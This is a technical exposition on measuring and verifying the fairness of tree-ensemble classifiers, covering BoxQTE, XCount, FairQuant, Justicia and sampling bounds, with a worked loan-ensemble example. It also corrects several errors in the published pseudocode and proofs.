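In the loan ensemble, decisions change with race exactly where age is at least 50 and income is below 600. At every income in this region, the model refuses applicants with some race codes and approves those with others, so for every applicant there, some other race code would reverse the decision. The region makes up $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ of the input space, so the flip rate is 0.30 and the measure is 0.70.

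With a tolerance of 100 for income and 10 for age, a tenth of each range, the share of counterexamples rises from 0.30 to about 0.40. One of the new counterexamples is a 45-year-old with income 650 and race code 3. The model approves this person whatever their race code, but refuses a 55-year-old with income 550 and race code 2, who is within the tolerance. The measure therefore mixes the effect of race with the ordinary effects of income and age.

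If no tree tests the protected attribute, the measure with a tolerance equals what Zhao and colleagues call the robustness measure, the share of inputs whose decision stays the same under small changes to any feature. A value below 1 would then not be evidence that the protected attribute affects the decision.

The confidence threshold can hide flips. With $\kappa = 0.7$, only applicants with sums above 0.85 or below −0.85 count. All the flips in the loan ensemble occur at sums between −0.77 and 0.30, so with zero tolerance the measure rises from 0.70 to 1.00. Zhao and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that organisations often exclude low-confidence outputs from decision-making. A lender that approves everyone with a positive sum does use those outputs, so it should set $\kappa = 0.5$.

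A second reason for the threshold is that a positive tolerance makes counterexamples inevitable wherever a decision depends on a continuous feature, since somebody is always just short of the cut-off. In a neural network, confidence falls gradually to one half at the cut-off, so with a higher $\kappa$ the people closest to it no longer count as counterexamples. In a tree ensemble, the output jumps at the cut-off. For example, an applicant with race code 1 and income 200 has a sum of 1.25 at age 49 and −0.77 at age 50, so the 49-year-old is still a counterexample at $\kappa = 0.7$.

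### Searching for pairs of boxes

Zhao and colleagues encode the ensemble twice in one formula for an SMT solver, once for the applicant $x$ and once for the comparison applicant $x'$. As before, path variables record which leaf each input reaches in each tree. Four more constraints complete the formula:

- The sum for $x$ is above $\ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$ or below minus that number, which means that the confidence exceeds $\kappa$.
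- The two applicants differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$ in each unprotected feature.
- They differ in at least one protected attribute.
- Their sums have opposite signs.

Each solution is a pair of applicants, and the path variables identify their two ensemble boxes. The paper prints the tolerance constraint with "less than" instead of "at most", which no pair can satisfy when $\varepsilon_i = 0$. The definition and the worked formula in the appendix both use "at most". The program must also use "at most", because otherwise every measure reported for zero tolerance would be exactly 1.

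The search then works as follows:

1. Find a box $B$ with confidence above $\kappa$.
2. Keep $x$ in $B$ and have the solver find the partner boxes, meaning every box $B'$ that contains a suitable $x'$.
3. For each partner, work out which inputs in $B$ it turns into counterexamples.
4. Compute the volume of the union of these regions and add it to the total.
5. Repeat until no confident box remains.

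For step 3, let $[l'_i, r'_i)$ be the partner's interval for feature $i$. The region is a product of one set $C_i$ per feature. For an unprotected feature,

$$C_i = B_i \cap [\,l'_i - \varepsilon_i,\ r'_i + \varepsilon_i).$$

For the protected attribute, $C_i$ is all of $B_i$ unless the partner allows only one value, such as race code 2. Applicants who already have that value cannot change to it, so the formula removes that value from $B_i$.

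The printed formula is correct for one protected attribute but not for several. Suppose that sex and race are both protected, that $B$ contains sex code 1 with race codes 0 and 1, and that $B'$ contains only sex code 0 with race code 0. An applicant with sex code 1 and race code 0 moves from $B$ to $B'$ by changing sex alone, but the formula removes race code 0 from the region and so misses this applicant. It should remove only applicants who share every protected value with $B'$, and here there are none. The error would make a model look fairer than it is, but it does not affect the published results, which treat one protected attribute at a time.

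### The volume of a union of boxes

The same applicant can be a counterexample with several partners, so adding up the regions would count some applicants more than once. In the loan ensemble, four boxes contain counterexamples, all of whom are applicants aged 50 or over.

| Box | Decision | Regions, by race code of the partner | Sum of regions | Volume of union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 300, race 0–1 | refuse | 0.06 (3–4) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
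| Income 300 to below 600, race 0–1 | approve | 0.06 (2) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Income below 600, race 2 | refuse | 0.03 (0–1), 0.06 (3–4) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Income below 600, race 3–4 | approve | 0.06 (0–1), 0.12 (2) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | | | **0.39** | **0.30** |

The sum of 0.39 is too high because an applicant with race code 2 and income 400 is counted twice, once for each of two partners. The program needs to take a union only within each box, since different boxes don't overlap and their totals can be added.

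Computing the volume of a union can itself be hard. The inclusion–exclusion formula has $2^k - 1$ terms for $k$ regions. Cutting the box along every edge of every region gives up to $(2k+1)^d$ cells in $d$ dimensions. Subtracting the regions from the box one after another is also possible, but Calzavara and colleagues warn that each subtraction may leave a number of pieces proportional to $d$, so the total can grow exponentially.

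There is probably no fast exact method for computing the volume of the union in the general case. If all features are binary, each region is a set of conditions joined by "and", so the union is a formula in disjunctive normal form. Its volume gives the number of solutions of that formula, and counting those is #P-complete. The calculation is manageable if a box has few partners or the regions differ in only a few features.

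### Bounds at any time, with a proof

BoxQTE can be stopped early. Let $V$ be the volume of the input space and $N$ the volume of the boxes found so far with confidence of at most $\kappa$, which a separate task lists. Let $E$ be the volume of the confident boxes whose search for partners is complete, and $S$ the volume of the counterexamples inside them. With $D = V - N$, the bounds are

$$\frac{E - S}{D} \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{D - S}{D}.$$

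Zhao and colleagues state this as a theorem and omit the proof, which is short. Write $C = |X_\kappa|$ and $U = |X_{\text{unfair}}|$, so that $M = (C-U)/C$. Three inequalities hold at every moment:

- $E - S \le C - U$, because the fair volume found so far is part of the true fair volume.
- $S \le U$, because the unfair volume found so far is part of the true unfair volume.
- $D \ge C$, because $D$ leaves out only boxes known to lack confidence, so it still includes every confident input.

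The lower bound follows from the first and third inequalities, and the upper bound from the second and third:

$$\frac{E-S}{D} \le \frac{C-U}{D} \le \frac{C-U}{C} = M, \qquad \frac{D-S}{D} = 1 - \frac{S}{D} \ge 1 - \frac{U}{D} \ge 1 - \frac{U}{C} = M.$$

A box can be added to $E$ only once the solver has found all its partners. Otherwise, $E - S$ would include counterexamples that the solver has not yet found, and the lower bound could be too high. The upper bound stays valid even when a box is unfinished, so counterexamples from that box could already lower it, but the published algorithm waits until the box is complete.

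The gap between the two bounds is $1 - E/D$. In the loan ensemble with $\kappa = 0.5$, the four largest boxes each have a volume of 0.12. Three of them contain no counterexamples, and the fourth contains only counterexamples. After these four boxes, $M$ is between 0.36 and 0.88. The two boxes of volume 0.08 contain no counterexamples and raise the lower bound to 0.52. Of the remaining six boxes, three contain no counterexamples and three contain only counterexamples, so the bounds meet at 0.70.

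The proof uses only the fact that the volumes of separate regions add up, so replacing each box's volume with its probability under some input distribution keeps the bounds valid. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the search already goes through essentially every box. A modified program could therefore bound the selection rates with little extra computation by adding each box's probability within each group to $L_a$ or subtracting it from $U_a$ during the search.

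### Three speed-ups

*Task priority* sends the largest boxes to the solver first. Each finished box narrows the gap between the bounds in proportion to its volume, so this order tightens them early.

*Task decomposition* splits a search into parts when it has accumulated too many constraints that exclude solutions already found. Each part covers a separate set of possible solutions and keeps only the constraints relevant to that set.

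*Box blocking* requires the next $x$ to lie outside the regions already recorded, so the solver skips partners that would add no new counterexamples. For example, one box in the loan ensemble has race code 2, age at least 50 and income below 600. If the solver first returns the partner with race codes 3–4, every input in the box is already recorded as a counterexample, so the partner with codes 0–1 is redundant.

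The printed constraint for this cannot be satisfied, because it requires some feature of $x$ to be both below $l'_i - \varepsilon_i$ and at least $r'_i + \varepsilon_i$. The solver would find no further solutions, and the search of each box would end after one partner. Replacing "and" with "or" makes the constraint place $x$ to one side of the recorded region, which matches the text.

The constraint should also cover only unprotected features. With zero tolerance and only one protected attribute, a box and its partner never share a protected value, so a condition on that attribute would always be true and the constraint would exclude nothing. The exception is when the region left out applicants who already have the partner's only protected value. The search must still be able to return them, since another partner may make them counterexamples.

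### Refinement, the rival method

Zhao and colleagues compare BoxQTE with *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a method developed for neural networks. DeepGemini makes two copies of a network that share the unprotected inputs but have separate protected ones. A verifier then checks whether the copies can produce different decisions within a given region. If they can't, DeepGemini counts the region as fair and includes its volume in the score. Otherwise, it halves the region along an unprotected feature and checks both halves. Xie and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the feature, found none that was best overall, and recommend trying a random choice first.

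This procedure gives only a lower bound on the fair share. A region containing only counterexamples fails the check, and so do both its halves, so DeepGemini keeps dividing it without ever recording it as unfair. On networks with five hidden layers that predict reoffending, the average score after half an hour was 51%, so the true share could have been anywhere from 51% to 100%.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) avoids this problem by computing a separate interval of possible outputs for each protected group. If all the intervals lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the region is fair. If one group's interval lies above the threshold and the other's below, changing the protected attribute reverses every decision in the region, and FairQuant adds the region to the unfair share. In the paper's example, a small hiring network has 30 combinations of interview score and experience.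 After the first split, FairQuant certifies the 12 combinations with a score of 4 or 5 as fair, so at least 40% of the space is fair.

Kim and colleagues prove that the fair and unfair shares FairQuant computes are both lower bounds, so one minus the computed unfair share is an upper bound on the true fair share. Zhao and colleagues write that refinement can provide only lower bounds, which is true of DeepGemini and of CegarQuant, the baseline they built for trees, but not of FairQuant.

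The same two-sided check could work for trees, using the score interval from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$ for each race code. In the loan ensemble, the sum for anyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600 is always −0.62 with race code 2 and 0.30 with codes 3–4, so the whole region is unfair. Two more checks show that race never changes the decision for people under 50 or people with an income of at least 600. Three regions are therefore enough to find the exact flip rate of 0.30. CegarQuant has no such check, so BoxQTE's advantage over it does not show that listing pairs of boxes is better than the best possible refinement.

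### Results on five datasets

Zhao and colleagues trained ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3 with XGBoost. The five datasets cover census incomes (Adult), a Portuguese bank's marketing (Bank), reoffending (COMPAS), German credit risk (Credit) and law students' bar exams (LSAC). The programs ran up to 17 tasks in parallel with a limit of 600 seconds.

The experiments compared BoxQTE with three variants of CegarQuant. The first variant splits regions at the midpoint of a random feature, the second splits them at a random threshold from the trees ("node refinement"), and the third uses tree thresholds first and midpoints afterwards. BoxQTE finished all 25 settings, in 131 seconds on average. The first CegarQuant variant finished 5, the second 9 and the third 6.

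With zero tolerance, the contest with node refinement was much closer. The table gives the running times in seconds.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Measure $M$ | BoxQTE | Node refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | age | 0.9964 | 26.4 | 49.8 |
| Adult | race | 1.0000 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Adult | gender | 1.0000 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Bank | age | 0.9183 | 101.9 | 63.2 |
| COMPAS | race | 0.9715 | 34.0 | 11.3 |
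| COMPAS | gender | 0.9854 | 33.5 | 5.1 |
| Credit | age | 0.9996 | 27.0 | 44.1 |
| Credit | gender | 0.9781 | 31.2 | unfinished |
| LSAC | race | 0.9991 | 226.3 | 311.5 |
| LSAC | gender | 1.0000 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Node refinement was faster on Bank and on both COMPAS settings. (The paper lists the measures for COMPAS and LSAC under "age" in one place, but the running times match those for race.) The three settings that finished in under 0.1 seconds took too little time to list every box. Most likely the trees never test the attribute, so the solver can immediately establish that no counterexample exists.

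With a tolerance of a tenth of each numerical feature's range, no variant of CegarQuant finished any of the 15 settings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that counterexamples form more complicated shapes in this case. Node refinement is also limited because it cuts only at thresholds. Those cuts are enough with zero tolerance, since a region that no threshold divides is then either entirely fair or entirely unfair. But a positive tolerance puts the edges of the unfair regions at a distance $\varepsilon_i$ from the thresholds. On Adult, node refinement stopped after about 190 seconds with almost nothing certified.

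In some of the other settings, the reported gaps exaggerate the baselines' distance from the true measure. CegarQuant computes no upper bound, so its gap is presumably the distance from its lower bound to 1. On Bank with zero tolerance, the mixed variant ended with a gap of 0.08. The true measure is 0.918, so the lower bound had nearly reached it, but the variant had not proved that the rest of the input space was unfair.

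Zhao and colleagues also switched off each speed-up in turn, in 15 settings with the same tolerance and $\kappa = 0.7$. The full tool finished all of them, in 129 seconds on average. It finished 12 without box blocking and 12 without task decomposition. All the unfinished runs were on LSAC, where the gap was 0.11 without box blocking and more than 0.5 without decomposition. Removing box blocking also made Adult take about three and a half times as long, and removing decomposition raised the time for Bank from 54 to 319 seconds. Removing task priority barely changed the total time but delayed useful bounds. In one run, the gap after 250 seconds was 0.014 with priority and 0.605 without it.

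They also used BoxQTE to produce individual examples of discrimination. Once the unfair regions are known, drawing examples from them takes a few seconds. BoxQTE found an average of about 504,000 examples in 50 seconds. The best of four competitors was AFT, an earlier tool by the same researchers, which found about 41,000 in an hour. BoxQTE's advantage was greatest where flips are rare. For age on Credit, where the flip rate is 0.04%, it produced nearly a million examples in 32 seconds, while the best competitor found 1,930 in an hour. However, BoxQTE needs access to the trees, while the competitors treat the model as a black box.

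All the experiments used ensembles of one size. Zhao and colleagues report that larger ones were not noticeably more accurate on these datasets. They acknowledge that computation grows with the number of pairs of boxes, which rises steeply with ensemble size. On LSAC with a tolerance, the computation already took up to 557 of the 600 seconds. XCount, from *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), approaches a similar counting problem with decision diagrams instead of pairs of boxes.

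### Reading the numbers

The share of the input space where changing a protected attribute could change the decision can be far from the share of people affected. Calzavara and colleagues trained random forests on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, and identified regions where changing sex might change the decision. For five trees of depth 5, these regions contained 0.3% of the test records but 34.8% of 100,000 random inputs. Both figures are upper limits on how often the decision changes, because the regions may include inputs whose decision stays the same.

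The same comparison shows that a flip rate is a property of the model rather than the dataset. The boosted trees that Zhao and colleagues trained on Adult had no flips by gender.

The measure also depends on how many values the attribute can take. An input counts as a flip by age if any other age would reverse the decision, even one sixty years away, whereas gender has only one alternative value in these datasets. The measures of 0.92 for age on Bank and 0.98 for gender on Credit are therefore not directly comparable.

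### What the flip rate implies for demographic parity

If the unprotected features have the same distribution in groups $a$ and $b$, the flip rate limits the parity difference. Write $f(a, z)$ for the decision on someone in group $a$ with unprotected features $z$, and let $Z$ be drawn from the common distribution. Then

$$|p_a - p_b| = \big|\mathbb{E}[f(a,Z) - f(b,Z)]\big| \;\le\; \Pr[f(a,Z) \ne f(b,Z)].$$

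The right-hand side is the flip rate between these two groups, which is at most the flip rate over all values of the attribute. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou prove the same relation in *Fairness Testing* (2017) for their tool Themis, which estimates both measures by random sampling.

The flip rate equals the parity difference when all flips favour the same group. In the loan ensemble, the decisions for codes 0–1 and code 2 differ only for applicants aged 50 or over with incomes from 300 to below 600. These applicants make up 15% of the input space, and all of them do better with code 0 or 1, so the flip rate and the parity difference between these groups are both 0.15. Flips in opposite directions offset each other in the parity difference, so a model can have equal selection rates and a high flip rate.

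Unprotected features rarely have the same distribution in every group, and when they don't, neither measure limits the other. Xie and colleagues call the absence of flips a stronger requirement than group fairness, but that is true only if the distributions are equal. Even with a measure of 1.0000 for gender on Adult, men and women can have very different selection rates because of correlated features such as hours worked. This happened with FairSquare's trees that did not use sex.

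A bound that allows for such differences needs a second term:

$$|p_a - p_b| \;\le\; \Pr_{Z \sim P_a}[f(a,Z) \ne f(b,Z)] + \mathrm{TV}(P_a, P_b).$$

Here $P_a$ and $P_b$ are the two groups' distributions of unprotected features, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of feature values. The bound follows from two steps. Changing only the protected attribute of the people in group $a$ moves the selection rate by at most the flip rate. Then replacing their unprotected features with those of group $b$ moves it by at most $\mathrm{TV}$.

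In the hiring example in which women have less experience, the flip rate is zero and the total variation distance is 0.38. The bound on the gap is therefore 38 percentage points, while the actual gap is 13. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) contains a more general result for rules that give similar people similar chances. The gap between two groups is at most their Earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. This distance equals the second term of the bound if people who differ only in the protected attribute are at distance 0 from each other and all other pairs of people are at distance 1.

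Changing the race code can change a decision even when selection rates are equal. Suppose that 40% of loan applicants with race code 0 or 1 earn below 300, that 40% of those with code 2 earn below 600, and that half of each income group is aged 50 or over. The model then refuses 20% of each race group, so both selection rates are 0.80 and demographic parity between them is exact. Yet every refused applicant would get the loan with race code 3, and a sixty-year-old with an income of 400 gets it with code 1 but not with code 2.

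## Counting regions with decision diagrams

BoxQTE finds pairs of boxes one at a time with an SMT solver. A program can instead store many regions in one compressed data structure, a decision diagram, and count them together. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues) presents XCount, a tool that counts grid cells this way.

### Thresholds as yes-or-no variables

XCount gives each threshold a Boolean variable that equals 1 if the feature is below the threshold. The loan ensemble has five variables: income below 300, income below 600, race below 2, race below 3 and age below 50. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. An income below 300 is also below 600, so the first variable can't be 1 while the second is 0. A feature with $h$ thresholds therefore has $h+1$ consistent settings, so 18 of the loan ensemble's 32 assignments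 are consistent, and each of these is a grid cell.

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same variables to answer a yes-or-no question. Its tool, SensPB, looks for two inputs that differ only in the protected features and get opposite decisions, both with at least a chosen confidence. It returns one such pair or reports that there is none. The paper proves that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-hard even for one protected feature and trees of depth 3. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves by a different argument that the problem stays NP-hard even if every tree has only a single test. Its tool handles up to 800 trees of depth 8 and steers the search towards pairs that resemble the training data, since a pair far from any real person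 is weak evidence against a model. Even a realistic pair does not show how common such pairs are.

XCount counts instead. Let $s(b)$ be the ensemble's score in cell $b$. For a maximum number $d$ of protected thresholds to cross and a score gap $G$, a cell $b$ is sensitive if some cell $b'$

- agrees with $b$ on every unprotected variable,
- differs from $b$ in at most $d$ protected variables, and
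- satisfies $|s(b) - s(b')| > G$.

The paper's example has two trees, a protected feature $f_0$ with thresholds 3 and 4, and another feature $f_1$ with thresholds 2 and 3. The thresholds divide the input space into $3 \times 3 = 9$ cells. For $d = 1$ and $G = 80$, 2 of the 9 cells are sensitive. When $f_1$ is below 2, the ensemble outputs 70 if $f_0$ is below 3 and −15 if $f_0$ is from 3 to below 4. Crossing the threshold at $f_0 = 3$ therefore changes the score by 85, which makes both cells sensitive. No other single crossing changes the score by more than 80.

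The condition depends on the change in score, so the count doesn't measure how often decisions flip. With race as the protected feature, $d = 1$ and $G = 0.8$, the loan ensemble has 14 sensitive cells out of 18, but crossing one race threshold reverses the decision in only 5 of them. With $G = 1$, no cell is sensitive because the largest change in score is 0.92, but the same 5 decisions flip.

The parameter $d$ counts thresholds, so one step in age may be a year or thirty years, depending on where the trees split. It has no natural meaning for race codes, because their order is arbitrary.

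### Adding trees as diagrams

An algebraic decision diagram represents a function from Boolean variables to numbers as a graph without cycles (Dudek, Phan and Vardi, 2019, *ADDMC*). It resembles a decision tree, but every path tests the variables in the same order, and branches that continue identically merge into one node. If the only end values are 0 and 1, the graph is a binary decision diagram, and a program can count the assignments that lead to 1 in a single pass from the bottom up.

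To add two diagrams, a program walks through both at once, starting at their roots. It branches on whichever variable comes first in the order and adds the two values when it reaches an end node in both. In the loan ensemble, the first tree has two tests and three leaves, and the third has one test and two leaves. Their sum has six different end values and five tests, because the third tree's age test is repeated under each of the first tree's three leaves.

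The direct way to count sensitive cells is to add all the trees' diagrams, copy the sum with the protected variables renamed, subtract one from the other, and mark the pairs of cells that meet the three conditions. The published pseudocode then counts pairs rather than cells, and only in the direction in which the score rises, so it would give 1 instead of 2 for the two-tree example. Counting cells requires using the absolute difference and then merging all marked pairs with the same first cell.

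The direct method runs out of memory because each addition can multiply the number of nodes, and merging helps only where parts of the sum coincide. The twelve boxes of the loan ensemble all have different sums, so its diagram needs twelve end nodes. An extreme case is an ensemble of fifty trees that each test a separate feature, where tree $i$ outputs either 0 or $2^i$. Every combination of outputs gives a different sum, so the diagram has $2^{50}$ end nodes, about $10^{15}$. Dudek and colleagues note that a good variable order can make a diagram exponentially smaller, but no order reduces the number of distinct sums.

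### One subproblem per pair of settings

XCount avoids the large diagram by fixing the protected features first. It lists their settings, forms every ordered pair of settings that differ by at most $d$ thresholds, and treats each pair as a separate subproblem. One protected feature with $h$ thresholds gives $2h$ ordered pairs when $d = 1$.

Within a subproblem, XCount prunes each tree once for each of the two settings of the protected feature and subtracts one pruned version from the other before summing the differences over the trees. A tree that never tests the protected feature is the same in both versions, so it cancels out.

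In the loan ensemble, the first tree outputs −0.02 for both race code 2 and codes 3–4, and the third tree ignores race, so neither tree contributes to the difference in output between the two groups. The second tree contributes 0.92 to the difference if income is below 600 and nothing otherwise. A diagram with one test, on income, therefore replaces the one with twelve end nodes.

This saving is possible only because XCount measures changes in score. At an income of 400, changing the race code from 2 to 3 raises the scores of a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old by 0.92 each, but changes only the 60-year-old's decision. Detecting that requires the full scores, including the outputs of the trees that ignore race.

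Naik and colleagues tested the effect of each step on 509 problems from the Adult census data. XCount solved 345 of them. It solved 197 when it added the diagrams before subtracting, and 68 with the single large diagram.

### Estimating the size of the union

The subproblems overlap because a cell can have partners on both sides. In the loan ensemble with $d = 1$ and $G = 0.8$, comparing codes 0–1 with code 2 gives 8 sensitive cells, and comparing code 2 with codes 3–4 also gives 8. Two cells are in both sets, so the total is 14.

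XCount estimates the size of the union by sampling. It adapts pepin, a method from Soos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter*:

1. Start with an empty sample and a sampling rate $p = 1$.
2. Take the next subproblem and remove from the sample every cell that is sensitive in it.
3. Choose how many new cells to draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is $p$ times the subproblem's number of sensitive cells.
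4. If the sample would reach a fixed limit, halve $p$ and drop each old or new cell with probability ½. Repeat until the sample fits.
5. Draw the new cells at random from the subproblem's sensitive cells and add them.
6. After the last subproblem, divide the sample size by $p$.

Without the removal in step 2, cells that belong to many subproblems would appear too often, as *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (2026) points out. That paper also applies the technique to Klee's measure problem, the task of computing the volume of a union of boxes. BoxQTE must solve the same problem inside each of its boxes, so a similar estimate might speed it up, but its bounds would then no longer be certain.

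The pseudocode for step 3 uses the number of solutions over the unprotected variables. Each solution represents two cells, one for each setting of the protected variable, so the mean has to be doubled. Otherwise, the estimate is about half the true count. The accuracy Naik and colleagues report suggests that their program counts the cells correctly.

If $C$ is the true count and $\hat C$ the estimate, the guarantee is

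$$\Pr\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,C \le \hat C \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The sample limit is usually $12\ln(24/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is about 6,600 cells, no matter how many the ensemble has.

The proof uses the fact that a Poisson variable with mean $\lambda$ differs from its mean by more than $\varepsilon\lambda$ with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2\lambda/3}$. The published version applies the same bound to each possible final value of $p$ and sums the bounds, but the sum stays within the claimed limit only if there are at most two such values. The theorem still holds, because doubling $p$ doubles $\lambda$ and squares the exponential factor, so the bounds shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small.

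The error is relative, so the estimate is as precise for a rare kind of sensitivity as for a common one. However, the guarantee is probabilistic, and a run that stops early estimates only the cells found so far, with no upper limit on the rest. The guarantee also applies to the trees after their leaf values are rounded. XCount kept three decimal places in the experiments, and rounding to the nearest thousandth can shift the difference between two scores by up to 0.001 per tree, or 0.1 for 100 trees. That shift is harmless when the gap is 2, but it is twice the gap of 0.05 used for two of the datasets.

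### How far the counting scales

Naik and colleagues ran 3,194 test problems from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each run had 1,800 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory. They compared XCount with the single diagram and with two general-purpose model counters, which count the solutions of a Boolean formula. Ganak computes the exact count, and ApproxMC estimates it.

| Method | Problems solved | Share |
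|---|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 | 49% |
| Ganak | 721 | 23% |
| ApproxMC | 579 | 18% |
| Single diagram | 153 | 5% |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as the next best method but left 51% unsolved. It solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. Its estimates were within 10% of the exact count in 99% of the cases where Ganak computed one, above the 90% guaranteed by $\delta = 0.1$.

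The problems test speed rather than fairness. The datasets include particle collisions and pictures of clothing, and the researchers usually picked the "protected" features at random. On most datasets they used $G = 2$. A change of that size can move a predicted probability from 0.27 to 0.73, which reverses the decision, or from 0.982 to 0.998, which hardly matters to the decision.

They also used XCount to study regularization, a training penalty that discourages overfitting. On the Adult data, they trained ensembles of 20, 30 and 40 trees at depths 3 and 4, with four strengths of an L1 penalty, and counted sensitive cells for thirteen features with $G = 0.5$. Stronger penalties reduced the number of sensitive cells and barely changed accuracy.

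An L1 penalty shrinks leaf values, which also shrinks the gaps between scores. Halving every leaf value in the loan ensemble changes no decision, yet with $d = 1$ and $G = 0.8$ the number of sensitive cells falls from 14 to 0. Naik and colleagues take the decline in their study as evidence that the count is a useful measure, but part of that decline could have the same cause. A gap that scales with each model's range of scores would help to separate this effect from a real drop in sensitivity.

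### What a cell count means

Naik and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a hypothetical regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. We can't check whether a model meets this limit by counting cells, because a narrow cell counts as much as a wide one.

Suppose a model scores applicants using income, which ranges from 0 to 1,000, and a two-valued protected attribute, which affects the score only at incomes of 990 or more. If incomes are uniformly distributed, the attribute affects the scores of 1% of applicants. Adding redundant thresholds, which are tests with the same value in both leaves, doesn't change any applicant's score.

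| Thresholds on income | Cells | Sensitive cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 500 and 990 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 990 and 995 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 990 and 98 others below it | 200 | 2 | 1% |

The share ranges from 1% to 67% for the same model behaviour, so a lender could pass the regulator's test by adding thresholds that don't change the model's predictions. Real ensembles contain many nearly redundant thresholds, such as tests at 300 and 301 in different trees. Comparing two models has the same problem, so the regularization study used the thresholds of all four models for each count. This makes the four counts comparable, but they still aren't probabilities.

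Turning the count into a probability requires a weight for each cell. Dudek and colleagues describe weighted model counting, in which each variable has one weight for "true" and another for "false", and an assignment's weight is the product of its variables' weights. If the features are independent, such weights can reproduce the input distribution exactly. Let $q_0,\dots,q_h$ be the probabilities of a feature's intervals, from lowest to highest and all positive. If "below threshold $i$" has weight 1 and "not below threshold $i$" has weight $q_i/q_{i-1}$, then the product of the feature's weights, multiplied by $q_0$, is the probability of its interval. For uniform incomes with thresholds at 300 and 600, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. An income of at least 600 is below neither threshold, so its weight is $0.3 \times 1 \times \tfrac43 = 0.4$. XCount would then also have to draw cells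 in proportion to their weights.

Dependent features are harder to handle because the weights become a function of several variables. Dudek and colleagues report that a diagram for the product of a formula and its weights is often too large even with the best variable order, so they sum out each variable as soon as no remaining factor uses it. This works for formulas that are products of small clauses, but an ensemble's decision is a threshold on a sum, which doesn't split into factors in that way.

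### Model counting for group fairness

A group's selection rate is the weighted count of the approved cells within it. Ghosh, Basu and Meel developed this idea for simpler classifiers before XCount. Their first tool, *Justicia*, handles single decision trees, linear classifiers and classifiers that are already logical formulas. It turns each test into a Boolean variable that is true with a given probability, and a solver computes the probability that the whole formula is true.

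In their example, a tree decides who gets health insurance. Applicants with fitness of at least 0.61 need an income of at least 0.29, and everyone else needs at least 0.69. Among people under 40, these three conditions hold with probabilities 0.82, 0.88 and 0.01, so the selection rate is

$$0.82 \times 0.88 + 0.18 \times 0.01 \approx 0.72.$$

For people aged 40 or over, the rate is 0.18. If the solver uses probabilities for the whole population instead of for each group, both rates are 0.43 and there is no disparity, because the tree never tests age.

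The two income tests depend on each other, since an income of at least 0.69 is also at least 0.29. Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding that implication to the formula. This excludes impossible combinations, but the remaining probabilities then add up to less than 1, so the weights have to change too. The dependence makes no difference in this tree, because no applicant goes through both income tests. It can matter in an ensemble, where the same applicant is usually tested against several thresholds on the same feature.

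Justicia can also let the solver choose the protected attributes to find the most and least favoured groups without checking every combination. On the Adult data, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest fell from about 0.9 with five racial groups to about 0.3 with forty groups defined by race, sex and age.

Naik and colleagues cite the later tool, FVGM, from *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel. It handles only linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold $\tau$. For independent yes-or-no features with whole-number weights $w_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, it computes the selection rate one feature at a time:

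$$S_i(\tau) = p_i\, S_{i+1}(\tau - w_i) + (1-p_i)\, S_{i+1}(\tau).$$

Different choices for the early features often leave the same remaining threshold, so storing each result saves most of the work.

The classifier in the paper's example approves an applicant if $P + Q + R - S \ge 2$, where $P$ is the protected attribute and $Q$, $R$ and $S$ are 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. If the variables are independent, the selection rates are 0.55 for $P = 1$ and 0.14 for $P = 0$. FVGM models dependence between variables with a Bayesian network learned from data. If $Q$ has probability 0.6 when $P = 1$ and 0.3 when $P = 0$, the rates become 0.65 and 0.11. FVGM goes through every combination of values of the variables in the network, so each additional variable can double the running time.

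Boosted trees with a single test each are also linear classifiers over the threshold variables. A version of FVGM's recursion that handles all thresholds on one feature together would therefore give their selection rates, if the leaf values are rounded. The recursion does not apply to deeper trees, because a leaf there depends on several variables.

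## Random sampling compared with boxes

All the methods so far use the ensemble's internal structure. An analyst can instead draw random applicants from the input distribution, run the model on each one and count the approvals. This gives a confidence interval instead of a guaranteed bound, but the work is small and easy to predict.

### How many applicants an estimate needs

By Hoeffding's inequality, a selection rate estimated from $n \ge \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ randomly sampled applicants is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. About 18,400 applicants are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. For a parity difference, the analyst can split the 5% chance of error between the two groups. About 21,900 applicants per group then put both rates within 0.01, so the difference is within 0.02. Applying the inequality directly to the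 difference between the two averages gives the same 0.02 bound with about 9,200 applicants per group, because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions.

A larger ensemble only makes each run slower, in proportion to the number of tests. In 50 trees of depth 3, an applicant goes through at most 150 tests. 18,400 applicants therefore require fewer than three million tests, which a compiled program can do in a fraction of a second.

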